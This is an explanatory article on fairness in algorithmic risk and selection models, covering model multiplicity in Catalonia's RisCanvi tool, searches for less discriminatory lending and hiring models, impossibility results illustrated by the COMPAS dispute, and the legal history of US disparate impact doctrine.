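Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will return to prison. Staff consider its risk levels in their evaluations, which judges take into account in parole decisions. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built possible replacements for RisCanvi using records of about 17,500 releases. They kept 78 simple scoring formulas that had similar accuracy and similarly small differences in error rates between groups, then tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

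Two randomly chosen formulas gave the same prediction for a random person 91 percent of the time, and all 78 formulas agreed about nearly 70 percent of people, even though the weights they gave to each input varied considerably. They disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the cutoff.

Singh and Castillo also proved how low average agreement can go. For K models with an average error rate L, it is at least

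1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

where μ = K × L is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ is the part of μ after the decimal point. For the two models in the ten-applicant example, μ is 0.4 and the minimum is 60 percent, which is exactly how often they agree. For 78 models that are wrong 35 percent of the time, roughly the error rate of the study's initial formulas on the 2019 releases, the minimum is about 54 percent. The observed 91 percent is far higher because the formulas tended to be wrong about the same people.

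Other equally accurate models might disagree more than these 78 formulas do. Singh and Castillo required every formula to lower the risk score when an inmate made progress in rehabilitation, and kept only those with small gaps between groups. They suggest that these requirements may have reduced disagreement. Earlier studies that selected models only for accuracy often found much more disagreement, including on data from COMPAS, the American risk score.

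To handle disagreements among the formulas, the researchers tested giving each inmate the lowest of the 78 scores, which means predicting a return to prison only if every formula does. The table shows the results for the 2019 releases, in percent. A false alarm is a wrong prediction that someone will return, and a miss is a wrong prediction that someone will not. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to people who returned and people who did not.

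| Method | False alarms among those who stayed out | Misses among those who returned | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current RisCanvi | 5.2 | 84.3 | 71.5 | 55.3 |
| One new formula (average of ten) | 43.0 | 17.0 | 64.6 | 70.0 |
| Lowest of 78 scores | 27.8 | 31.1 | 71.2 | 70.6 |

Compared with a single new formula, the policy would have produced about 200 fewer false alarms and 77 more misses. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, so the policy mainly exchanged one kind of error for the other. Overall accuracy rose because most people did not return to prison. The new formulas also tended to overestimate risk because their training data for recent years included only people who had returned. A single formula with a higher cutoff might have had much the same effect, but it would not have guaranteed each inmate the most lenient of the 78 results.

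Singh and Castillo argue that inmates should get the benefit of the doubt when the decision is a punishment, and acknowledge that this reduces public safety. They tested only predictions, so the effect on decisions by prison staff and judges is unknown.

### Whether the difference reaches a decision

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, did measure decisions, in a field experiment at a selective American university. They built two models that predicted the chance of admission from past decisions. One was trained on applicants from 2020–21 and the other on those applicants plus the previous year's. On the same set of applicants, which neither model had been trained on, their AUCs were 0.869 and 0.878. For each of 19,545 applications in 2022, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of the two models, chosen at random.

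The two models gave different scores to 73.2 percent of applicants, with an average difference of 1.49 points across all applicants. These figures overstate the effect of chance, because one model had an extra year of data. The 73.2 percent also includes applicants whose scores differed by only one point, such as a 5 and a 6.

In this experiment, the university admitted about 4.4 percent of applicants whose officers saw the higher of two model scores and 4.0 percent of those whose officers saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant. It did not grow consistently as the scores moved further apart, and there was no clear effect among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

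However, the result doesn't rule out a modest effect. The margin of error ranges from a loss of about 0.2 percentage points to a gain of about 1.1. When 4 percent of applicants get in, a gain of one point would raise a person's chance by a quarter.

It is also unclear why the scores mattered so little. Officers may have ignored them, or used them but given little weight to small differences. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, but that would happen even if nobody looked at the scores, because the models were trained to predict the university's decisions.

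The university presented the score as a rough aid and did not use it as a cutoff at any stage. Other institutions may follow scores more closely. Lee and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Virginia, where higher risk scores led judges to impose longer sentences. At Robin and Alex's call centre, the software rejects everyone below 65, so no recruiter can overrule a rejection caused by an unlucky random seed.

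### Choosing the model with the smaller gap

Predictive multiplicity also lets an employer choose between equally accurate models. In the ten-applicant example, Model 1 invites four of the five As and one of the five Bs, a gap of 60 percentage points. Model 2 invites two As and three Bs, a gap of 20 points in the other direction. If those results held for future applicants, the employer could reduce disparate impact by using Model 2, without losing accuracy.

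Model 2 would then be a less discriminatory alternative. Under American law, a firm that could have used such an alternative may be liable for the disparate impact of the model it chose. Lenders have the most experience searching for these alternatives. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and others involved in American lending for *The Fair Lending Model*. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a compliance team, but methods of searching for alternatives varied widely.

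In one simple method, a firm trains many models with different seeds or random samples of the data, discards those that are not accurate enough, and chooses the one with the smallest gap in selection rates between groups. The models do not need the protected trait as an input, since the firm uses it only to compare the finished models.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show why good results on existing records are not enough. Suppose a rule invites everyone recorded as having stayed a year, plus everyone who has applied since. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no gap among the new applicants, but it is useless for hiring. They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate on new people and have a significantly smaller gap.

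Developers normally test a model on data that they kept out of training. In a lawsuit, both sides may already have seen all the data, so a court would have to use other evidence, such as whether the proposed model is much more complex than the original. A claimant who has seen what happened after the model's launch could also pick an alternative that the firm could not have identified beforehand. Laufer and colleagues think data from after the launch is a poor basis for deciding whether the firm did wrong, but useful for choosing a better model for the future.

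A definition based on overall accuracy could allow an alternative that is less accurate for one group. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for both groups. It also offers a statistical test that regulators with limited data can use to check whether such an alternative exists. Model 2 meets the accuracy requirement on the ten applicants, since each model makes one mistake in each group.

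### How much room there is

Laufer and colleagues prove that narrowing the gap in acceptance rates between groups necessarily lowers accuracy only when a model is already very accurate, though a firm might argue that it always does. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of groups A and B, and 60 As and 40 Bs would repay. A perfect model accepts exactly those people, which leaves a gap of 20 percentage points. Closing the gap takes at least 20 mistakes, such as rejecting 20 As who would repay, and reduces accuracy to 90 percent. So if the lender's current model is 80 percent accurate, a different set of decisions would be more accurate and have no gap.

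The proof shows that such decisions exist, but not that a lender could find them. Reaching the 90 percent in this example requires knowing who will repay, and a model trained on credit files may never come close to that.

Finding the best alternative can also be computationally hard. Laufer and colleagues show that it is NP-hard even when a firm knows how common each kind of applicant is in each group and how likely each kind is to repay, so no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time. But they also give an efficient method for getting as close to the best answer as the firm wants, so the difficulty is a weak excuse if the law asks only for a substantial improvement.

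### Whether the gains hold on new data

Laufer and colleagues tested the simple search on two standard datasets, Adult, where models predicted who had a high income, and German Credit, where they predicted who was creditworthy. The researchers repeatedly drew 100 models, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of records, and tested it on records they had not used for training or selection. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the models searched. Usefulness is the share of suitable people selected minus a weighted share of unsuitable people selected.

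| Dataset and search | Change in gap (points) | Change in usefulness (points) | How often the choice had the smallest gap on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree, new samples | −4.5* | −1.1 | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression, new samples | −1.7* | −1.9* | 64% |
| Adult, random forest, new seeds | −0.6* | +1.3* | 30% |
| Adult, random forest, new samples | −1.0* | +1.2* | 37% |
| German, decision tree, new samples | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1% |
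| German, logistic regression, new samples | −1.4 | −0.6 | 2% |
| German, random forest, new seeds | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4% |
| German, random forest, new samples | −0.6 | +0.3 | 1% |

\* Statistically significant

On Adult, the gap fell in every search, and the random forests also became more useful. On German Credit, no change was significant, and the search found the best model about as often as picking at random from 100 would. German Credit has only 1,000 records and its gap was small to begin with, so differences between models were mostly noise.

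The last column shows that even successful searches often rejected a model that later turned out to have a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing firms merely for considering and rejecting such a model.

New records from the same dataset are an easier test than real use. Amsterdam's reweighted welfare model looked much fairer on past applications than in its pilot. A lender would need to keep measuring the gap after it starts using the chosen model.

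### When to stop searching

Firms have objected that a search for alternative models could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for stopping. The firm decides how much improvement would make another model worth training. If a model costs $50 to train and the firm values a one-point reduction in the gap between groups at $100, it trains another only if it expects an average reduction of at least half a point.

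The firm cannot calculate that average exactly, because it has not seen every model that its training method could produce. But the average improvement equals the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by how much it would improve the gap if it did. The improvement can't be larger than the current best gap, since no gap is smaller than zero. After t models, where t is at least 2, the upper limit on the chance is

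p = 1 − [(t − 1) / α + 1]^(−1/(t − 1))

where α is the accepted risk that the limit will fail at some point in the search. Suppose α is 5 percent and the smallest gap found so far is 10 points. After 11 models, p is 0.41, so the next model would reduce the gap by at most 4.1 points on average. After 101 models, p is 0.073 and the limit is 0.73 points. If the smallest gap is still 10 points after 158 models, the limit falls below half a point and the firm can stop.

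The rule is cautious. Before anyone sees the results, the last of 101 random models has only about a 1 percent chance of being the best. The rule's limit is higher than that because it must hold whenever the firm decides to stop, even after an unlucky run of models.

The model that looks best after a long search has usually benefited from luck in the test data, so its true gap tends to be larger than the measured one. The rule assumes that this effect does not shrink as the search continues. The rule puts an upper limit on the benefit of training another model, but does not guarantee that the chosen model's gap will be small.

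Hays and colleagues tested the rule on the Adult dataset, employment records from Alabama and mortgage records from New York. The gap in selection rates often differed by about 20 points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually differed by less than five. They trained on small samples but measured these figures on the full datasets, so the differences weren't just noise from a small test set. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. Following the rule generally meant training tens of models more than necessary, and even more with logistic regression and on the mortgage data.

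The spread of 20 points is much larger than the reductions of 0.6 to 4.5 points that Laufer and colleagues found on the Adult dataset. The spread is the difference between the extremes among thousands of models, while Laufer and colleagues compared the best of 100 models with the average. Hays and colleagues also drew samples of only 3,000 records, and models vary more when trained on less data. They expect smaller gains for lenders with hundreds of thousands of records. Training cost only about $0.00004 per model in their experiment, but it would cost more with larger datasets.

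The rule covers only repeated runs of one training procedure. A firm could satisfy it and still use a badly chosen label, such as cost in the American health programme, and retraining with new random seeds would not fix that.

### Searching deliberately

Training models at random until one has a small gap between groups' selection rates is inefficient. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with the most accurate decisions and changes those that reduce accuracy the least. Accepting an applicant with a 55 percent chance of repaying is right 55 percent of the time, and rejecting them is right 45 percent of the time, so changing the decision from accept to reject lowers expected accuracy for that person by 10 percentage points. For an applicant with a 95 percent chance, the same change lowers it by 90 points. The method rejects borderline applicants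 from the group with the higher selection rate, or accepts borderline applicants from the other group, until the gap closes or accuracy has fallen by the maximum allowed.

On German Credit and a set of American health records, this eliminated the gap and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On Adult, eliminating the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. Randomly chosen models with the same allowed loss of accuracy had much larger gaps on average, although on German Credit, with an allowed loss of two points, the best few percent of them could reduce the gap by 46 percent.

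These figures show what is possible in principle. The method can change any individual decision, so it may produce a pattern that ordinary training could not reproduce. It also uses group membership to decide whose result to change. Two applicants with the same 55 percent chance could get different decisions because they belong to different groups. Lipton and colleagues described this conflict between disparate impact and disparate treatment. Choosing among finished models avoids using group membership in individual decisions, but usually achieves less.

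A rejected applicant who sues has a harder task than the firm, because the applicant may have neither the training data nor the money to train a comparable model. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for how the best trade-off between prediction error and the gap changes with a model's size and the amount of training data. The applicant would train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to them, and estimate whether a model as large as the firm's could have had a smaller gap with no loss of accuracy. The firm would still have to provide a small sample of its training data and estimates of the model's size and the amount of training data. Test data should be easier to get, because both sides use it earlier in the case. Cen and colleagues have tested the formula only on artificial data, where it worked even when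 some of its assumptions did not hold.

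## Proofs: which definitions of fairness can hold together

The goal of the searches for less discriminatory models was mostly a small gap in selection rates. A firm that aimed instead for equal error rates, or for scores that mean the same thing in every group, might choose a different model. Researchers have written these aims as formulas and proved that some of them conflict, whatever method produces the decisions.

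### Similar people, similar treatment

Individual fairness is the requirement that people who are similar for the task receive similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, a paper published in final form in 2012, express it as a formula:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between two people, x and y, on a measure designed for the task. Mx and My are their chances of each possible outcome, and D is the distance between those chances. If the only outcomes are an interview or no interview, D can be the difference between their chances of an interview. If Robin and Alex are 0.1 apart and Robin has a 90 percent chance of an interview, Alex must have at least an 80 percent chance.

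A strict cutoff breaks this rule because nearly identical applicants on either side of it get opposite results. An employer could comply by drawing lots for interviews, with each applicant's chance rising gradually with their score. Dwork and colleagues show that linear programming, a standard and efficient technique, finds the system that best serves the employer's aims within the rule. But a lottery that gives everyone the same chance also complies, so a system can follow the rule without being any good at finding capable people.

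The main difficulty is deciding who sets the measure. If it counts only experience and test marks, Robin and Alex are identical and must have the same chance. If it also counts distance from work, they may count as very different. The dispute about commuting therefore becomes a dispute about how to choose d. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator could impose the measure or a civil rights organisation could propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision. They acknowledge that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is among the hardest parts of their framework. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions a proposal to include a human arbiter instead. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that even with an agreed measure, a method that has data on only a sample of people cannot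 guarantee that the condition holds for every pair.

### Criteria for groups

Group criteria need no measure of similarity, because they compare totals. Let Y be 1 for people who have the predicted outcome and 0 for everyone else, let S be the score, and let "flagged" mean that the score is above the cutoff. For groups A and B, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines these criteria, among others:

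- Equal selection rates: P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B)
- Equal false positive rates: P(flagged | Y = 0, A) = P(flagged | Y = 0, B)
- Equal miss rates: P(not flagged | Y = 1, A) = P(not flagged | Y = 1, B)
- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) for every score s
- Equal precision: P(Y = 1 | flagged, A) = P(Y = 1 | flagged, B)

Calibration does not guarantee equal precision, although both concern what a score means. If most flagged members of one group score far above the cutoff and most flagged members of the other score just above it, a larger share of the first group's flags will be correct.

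Dwork and colleagues object that equal selection rates can still be obviously unfair to individuals. An employer could interview the same share of both groups but deliberately pick the weakest candidates from the group it dislikes, perhaps to justify its dislike. They also show that individual fairness guarantees similar selection rates only if the groups as a whole are close on the chosen measure.

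### Changing one person's race

Kusner and colleagues proposed another criterion for individuals in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A prediction is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) gives the formula:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here, a is the person's actual group, x stands for the other facts on record, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received as a member of group a′.

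This is stricter than deleting the group column, because membership of another group might have changed the other inputs too. In the town with two postcodes, a qualified B from the South scores 0.48. If this person would have had an 80 percent chance of living in the North as an A, their expected score would have been 0.67, so the model fails. If group membership is correlated with where people live but doesn't influence it, the score would have stayed at 0.48 and the model passes. The records look the same in both cases, so an auditor needs a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about what influences what. The guarantee holds only if those assumptions are close to the truth.

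Critics also ask what it would mean to change a person's race. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, cite the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which here means that nobody can change a person's race and leave everything else the same. Someone born into another race might have had other parents, schools and neighbours, and it is unclear which of these should change too. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that an analyst must first choose which hypothetical worlds to consider and how to judge how close they are to the real one. A partial answer is to change only how a decision-maker perceives someone's race, as paired-application tests do with names, but this leaves out the indirect influences that counterfactual fairness was meant to cover.

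Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that the criterion can rule out every useful decision. Suppose a college sees only race and test score, and any applicant might have had any score if they were of another race. Under the criterion, the highest chance of admission that any applicant has must equal a weighted average of the chances of applicants of another race, across all test scores. None of those chances is higher, so all of them must equal it. Everyone else's chance must equal an average of those same chances, so the college has to admit all applicants with equal probability, whatever their scores. The college could still distinguish between applicants if it had information about them that race does not affect.

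### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between group criteria became widely known through COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the following two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts scores of 5 or more as higher risk and a new arrest as reoffending.

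| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those with no new arrest were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that its score was about equally precise for both races. It argued that unequal error rates naturally result from applying an unbiased score to groups whose scores are distributed differently.

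ProPublica and Northpointe counted the same mistakes but divided them by different totals. COMPAS gave higher-risk ratings to 805 Black and 349 white defendants who had no new arrest. ProPublica divided these numbers by all defendants of each race with no new arrest, which gives 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. Northpointe's measure divides them by all defendants of each race with a higher-risk rating, which gives 37 and 41 percent. These percentages are easy to confuse, and in its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica described the 45 and 23 percent as shares of higher-risk defendants. The same article quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a score might be unbiased from a sentencer's perspective but biased from a defendant's.

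According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error in the data also inflated the share of people with a new arrest from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. ProPublica's main finding still holds, because the false positive and miss rates are each calculated only among people with the same outcome and so hardly change. But with the corrected share and the same error rates, overall precision would fall from 61 to about 52 percent, which means COMPAS was less reliable than either side's figures suggested.

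### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that Northpointe's equal precision made ProPublica's unequal error rates unavoidable. Suppose that a share p of N people reoffend. With a miss rate of FNR, a tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) people. If its precision is PPV, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for each correct one. Multiplying these gives the number of false flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

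FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

When two groups have the same precision and miss rate, their false positive rates differ if and only if their base rates p differ. The table gives an example with a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3.

| | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 300 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 210 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 140 | 140 |
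| Do not reoffend | 300 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

The tool makes the same number of correct flags in both groups, and 140 false flags in each. But one group has 300 people who should not be flagged and the other has 700, so the false positive rates are about 47% and 20%. With equal precision and miss rates, the tool can avoid this gap only by making no false flags, which makes the false positive rate zero in every group.

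A court that wants equal false positive rates therefore has to give up something else. Chouldechova calculates that if precision had to stay equal, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to that for white defendants would raise their miss rate from 28 to about 70 percent. At least in some cases, Chouldechova prefers to let precision differ, for example by using different cutoffs. In the table, if both groups had a false positive rate of 20 percent and a miss rate of 30 percent, precision would be 78 percent in the group with the higher base rate and 60 percent in the other, so a flag would be less reliable in the second group. A bill proposed in Idaho in 2019 would have required equal error rates for tools used before trial, but it did not pass.

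ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported these results to a wider public. The headline is too strong, because unequal error rates are inevitable only when an imperfect tool is equally precise for groups with different base rates.

Chouldechova also calculated how the gap could affect sentences. Suppose a judge gives everyone with a higher-risk rating the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentences of Black and white defendants would then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the longest and shortest sentences. If that difference is 12 months, the COMPAS figures would make the average sentence about 2.6 months longer for Black defendants. Longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap. Among defendants with no new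 arrest, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets extra support rather than punishment, and a false positive may then benefit the person flagged.

### The same conflict without a cutoff

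Equal precision and equal error rates depend on where a court sets its cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- In each group, the scores are correct probabilities, so 30 percent of the people who score 0.3 have the outcome.
- People who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
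- People who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that all three can hold only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof is short. If the scores are correct probabilities, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average score of those who do not. Then:

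p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

If y is less than 1, this can be rearranged as x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). When x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is too, so the base rates must be equal. The exception is y = 1, where x must be 0. Everyone with the outcome then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

The theorem applies to human judgement as well as software, and it still holds if the score uses people's group membership. When base rates differ, calibration in this sense also rules out equal average scores across whole groups, because it requires each group's average score to equal its base rate. If the groups have the same base rate, giving everyone that rate as a score meets all three conditions but doesn't distinguish between people.

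### How far the proofs reach

A regulator might accept small violations. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the conditions nearly hold, then prediction must be nearly perfect or base rates nearly equal. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) puts a simple limit on how small the violations can be. For a calibrated score, take the gap between the groups' average scores among people with the outcome and the gap among people without it, and average the two in proportion to how common each outcome is in one of the groups. The result is at least:

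difference in base rates × average error of the scores in the other group

If base rates are 12 points apart and scores are off by 0.4 on average, the combined gap is at least 4.8 points. If base rates are two points apart, with the same error, the minimum is 0.8 points, which many people would consider negligible. Greater accuracy also lowers the minimum. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) similarly concludes that accuracy and fairness are complements in models that are calibrated overall, although improving accuracy can worsen a particular measure of fairness.

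*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes two ways around the conflict. One is to calibrate the scores but make decisions by a separate rule with equal error rates, which is possible under certain conditions. The other relies on people changing their behaviour in response to the rule. For example, a lending rule that gives people a stronger reason to repay can change the base rate. The paper proves that a suitable rule can then achieve both equal error rates and equal precision. Chouldechova's identity implies that an imperfect rule can do this only if people's responses make the base rates equal. The proof shows that such a rule exists in a model of behaviour, but it doesn't show that a court or lender could find it.

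The proofs also take the labels as given. COMPAS's label is a new arrest, but courts care about new offences. Chouldechova cites 2015 figures showing that American police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes. If police catch reoffenders in one group more often, the recorded base rates can differ even when the true ones are equal. The theorem would then rule out an imperfect score that meets all of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions for arrests, but not one that meets them for actual offences.

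How far arrests misrepresent who commits crime depends on the offence. An earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) cites evidence that arrests for violent crime roughly match the racial mix of offenders in victims' reports, while drug arrests are skewed against Black and Hispanic people. In Broward County, 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offence, so at least part of that gap probably reflects a real difference in offending.

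Equalizing base rates in the training data does not solve the problem. Sariola and colleagues did this with hiring data in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). The result looked fair on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10 percent remained when they checked it against data from an audit study.

### Whether equal error rates help anyone

The impossibility results matter less if some of the conflicting criteria are poor goals. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equal error rates are a poor goal and can harm the people they are meant to protect. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected traits if they help, and then applying the same cutoff to everyone. This resembles individual fairness with risk as the measure of similarity, except that a strict cutoff can treat people with nearly equal risk differently.

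The argument is easiest to follow in Corbett-Davies and colleagues' later example of diabetes screening, because the people screened also receive the benefit and there are enough tests for everyone. About 11 percent of Asian Americans and 9 percent of white Americans have diabetes. Screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5 percent would cover 81 percent of Asian Americans and 69 percent of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, it would cover 79 and 67 percent, so the false positive rates are unequal too. A hospital could screen 75 percent of both groups by raising the cutoff to 2.2 percent for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1 percent for white Americans. But this would deny some Asian Americans a worthwhile test and give some white Americans a test that wasn't worth the trouble.

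Corbett-Davies and Goel apply the same reasoning to the Broward County data. Suppose the best policy is to detain defendants with at least a 25 percent risk of violent reoffending. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would then be to set the cutoff at about 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its explanation fits only this order.) Courts would detain some white defendants below the 25 percent threshold and release some Black defendants above it. If most violence happens within communities, much of the harm from those releases would fall on Black neighbourhoods.

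A developer could meet a requirement for equal false positive rates by using worse information, although some researchers hope the requirement would push developers to collect better information about the group with more false positives. Corbett-Davies and Goel show this by replacing high and low risk scores for Black defendants with averages, which moved many people below the 25 percent cutoff. By the time false positive rates were equal, the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

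Calibration is easy to abuse in a similar way. Suppose Black and white residents of the same postcode default equally often, but Black applicants mostly live in postcodes with high default rates. If a bank based its scores only on postcode, the scores would be calibrated by race, but the bank could reject creditworthy Black applicants by ignoring their incomes and payment histories. Scores can also be calibrated for one trait but not another. COMPAS scores were roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Among defendants in Broward County with a score of 7, about 55 percent of women and 65 percent of men reoffended, so a judge who treated women and men with that score alike would have been too harsh on the women.

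Defenders of equal error rates have several replies. Kleinberg and colleagues consider calibration crucial but think it may still be important to know when a score makes more serious errors about one group. Chouldechova's sentencing example gives a reason. When a high score brings a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates mean that one group's innocent members bear more of the punishment. Corbett-Davies and Goel can answer that the gap alone does not show its cause, which could be a stricter standard for one group or a difference in base rates. This is a good objection to treating unequal error rates as proof of discrimination, but it does not reduce the extra punishment.

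Their case for a single cutoff also depends on conditions they state. The risk estimates must be accurate, and mistakes must do equal harm to everyone. For example, if detention does more damage to Black defendants or their families than to white ones, a higher cutoff for Black defendants could be justified. The calculation must also include any important effects on other people. Diabetes screening comes close to meeting these conditions. Detention does not meet them as well, because arrests are an imperfect measure of crime and the person detained bears much of the harm from a policy meant to protect others.

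## Legal record: the disparate impact test and its present standing

American law does not adopt any of these formulas. A gap in selection rates can start a disparate impact case, but the result depends on why the employer or lender uses the rule behind the gap and whether another rule would have worked as well. Since 2025 the federal government has been abandoning such cases and arguing that the doctrine as usually applied is unconstitutional. Private claimants can still sue, and one group is using the doctrine to challenge widely used AI screening software.

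### From Griggs to the housing decision

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had kept Black employees in its worst-paid jobs. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began to require a written test for better jobs. It also required a high-school diploma, though neither requirement had much to do with doing the jobs well. At the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had a diploma, compared with 12 percent of Black men.

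In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer may not use a neutral-looking requirement that disproportionately excludes Black applicants unless the requirement is related to job performance. It ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The doctrine entered employment law through this decision rather than the text of the Act, as *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) points out, and its status was always somewhat uncertain.

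The Court made these cases harder to win in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), which concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery. Most cannery workers were nonwhite, while most people in the other jobs were white. The Court held that this imbalance was not enough, because a claimant must identify the particular practice that causes a disparity. It also held that an employer need only offer evidence of a business reason, and that the claimant must then persuade the court that the reason is inadequate. The first holding still stands, but Congress reversed the second in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII and made employers prove their justification.

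In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act of 1968 also allows disparate impact claims. A Dallas organisation had complained that a Texas agency was giving too many tax credits to low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few to housing in white suburbs. The Court warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions, and called for a "robust causality requirement". The organisation then lost in the trial court because it had not shown that a specific policy caused the disparity.

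### A disparity and its cause

A disparate impact case under Title VII now has three steps. The claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer proves this, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

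Suppose 600 white people and 200 Black people apply to Robin and Alex's call centre, and the software selects 300 of the white applicants and 60 of the Black applicants for interview. The selection rates are 50 and 30 percent. To link this gap to the software, the claimant needs figures from the screening stage, because figures for the people hired would also include the effects of the interviews.

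A claimant could single out the weight on distance in a formula as simple as the call centre's. Larger models spread information about race over so many inputs that nobody may be able to say which one is responsible. Under the 1991 Act, which Congress wrote long before such models were common, a court may treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. A claimant could therefore probably challenge a model's score without explaining how the model calculates it.

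The best-known measure of the size of a gap is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The call centre's ratio is 30/50, or 0.6, so its software falls short of the threshold. The rule is easy to apply but a poor test of whether a gap is real or serious.

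| Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | Fails | Easily |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | Passes | Almost certainly not |
| 980 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.92 | Passes | Almost certainly not |

In the first row, drawing lots would leave group B with three places or fewer about a third of the time. In the second, the employer passes although 500 fewer members of group B get through. In the last, the ratio is high because nearly everyone succeeds, but members of group B are five times as likely to be rejected.

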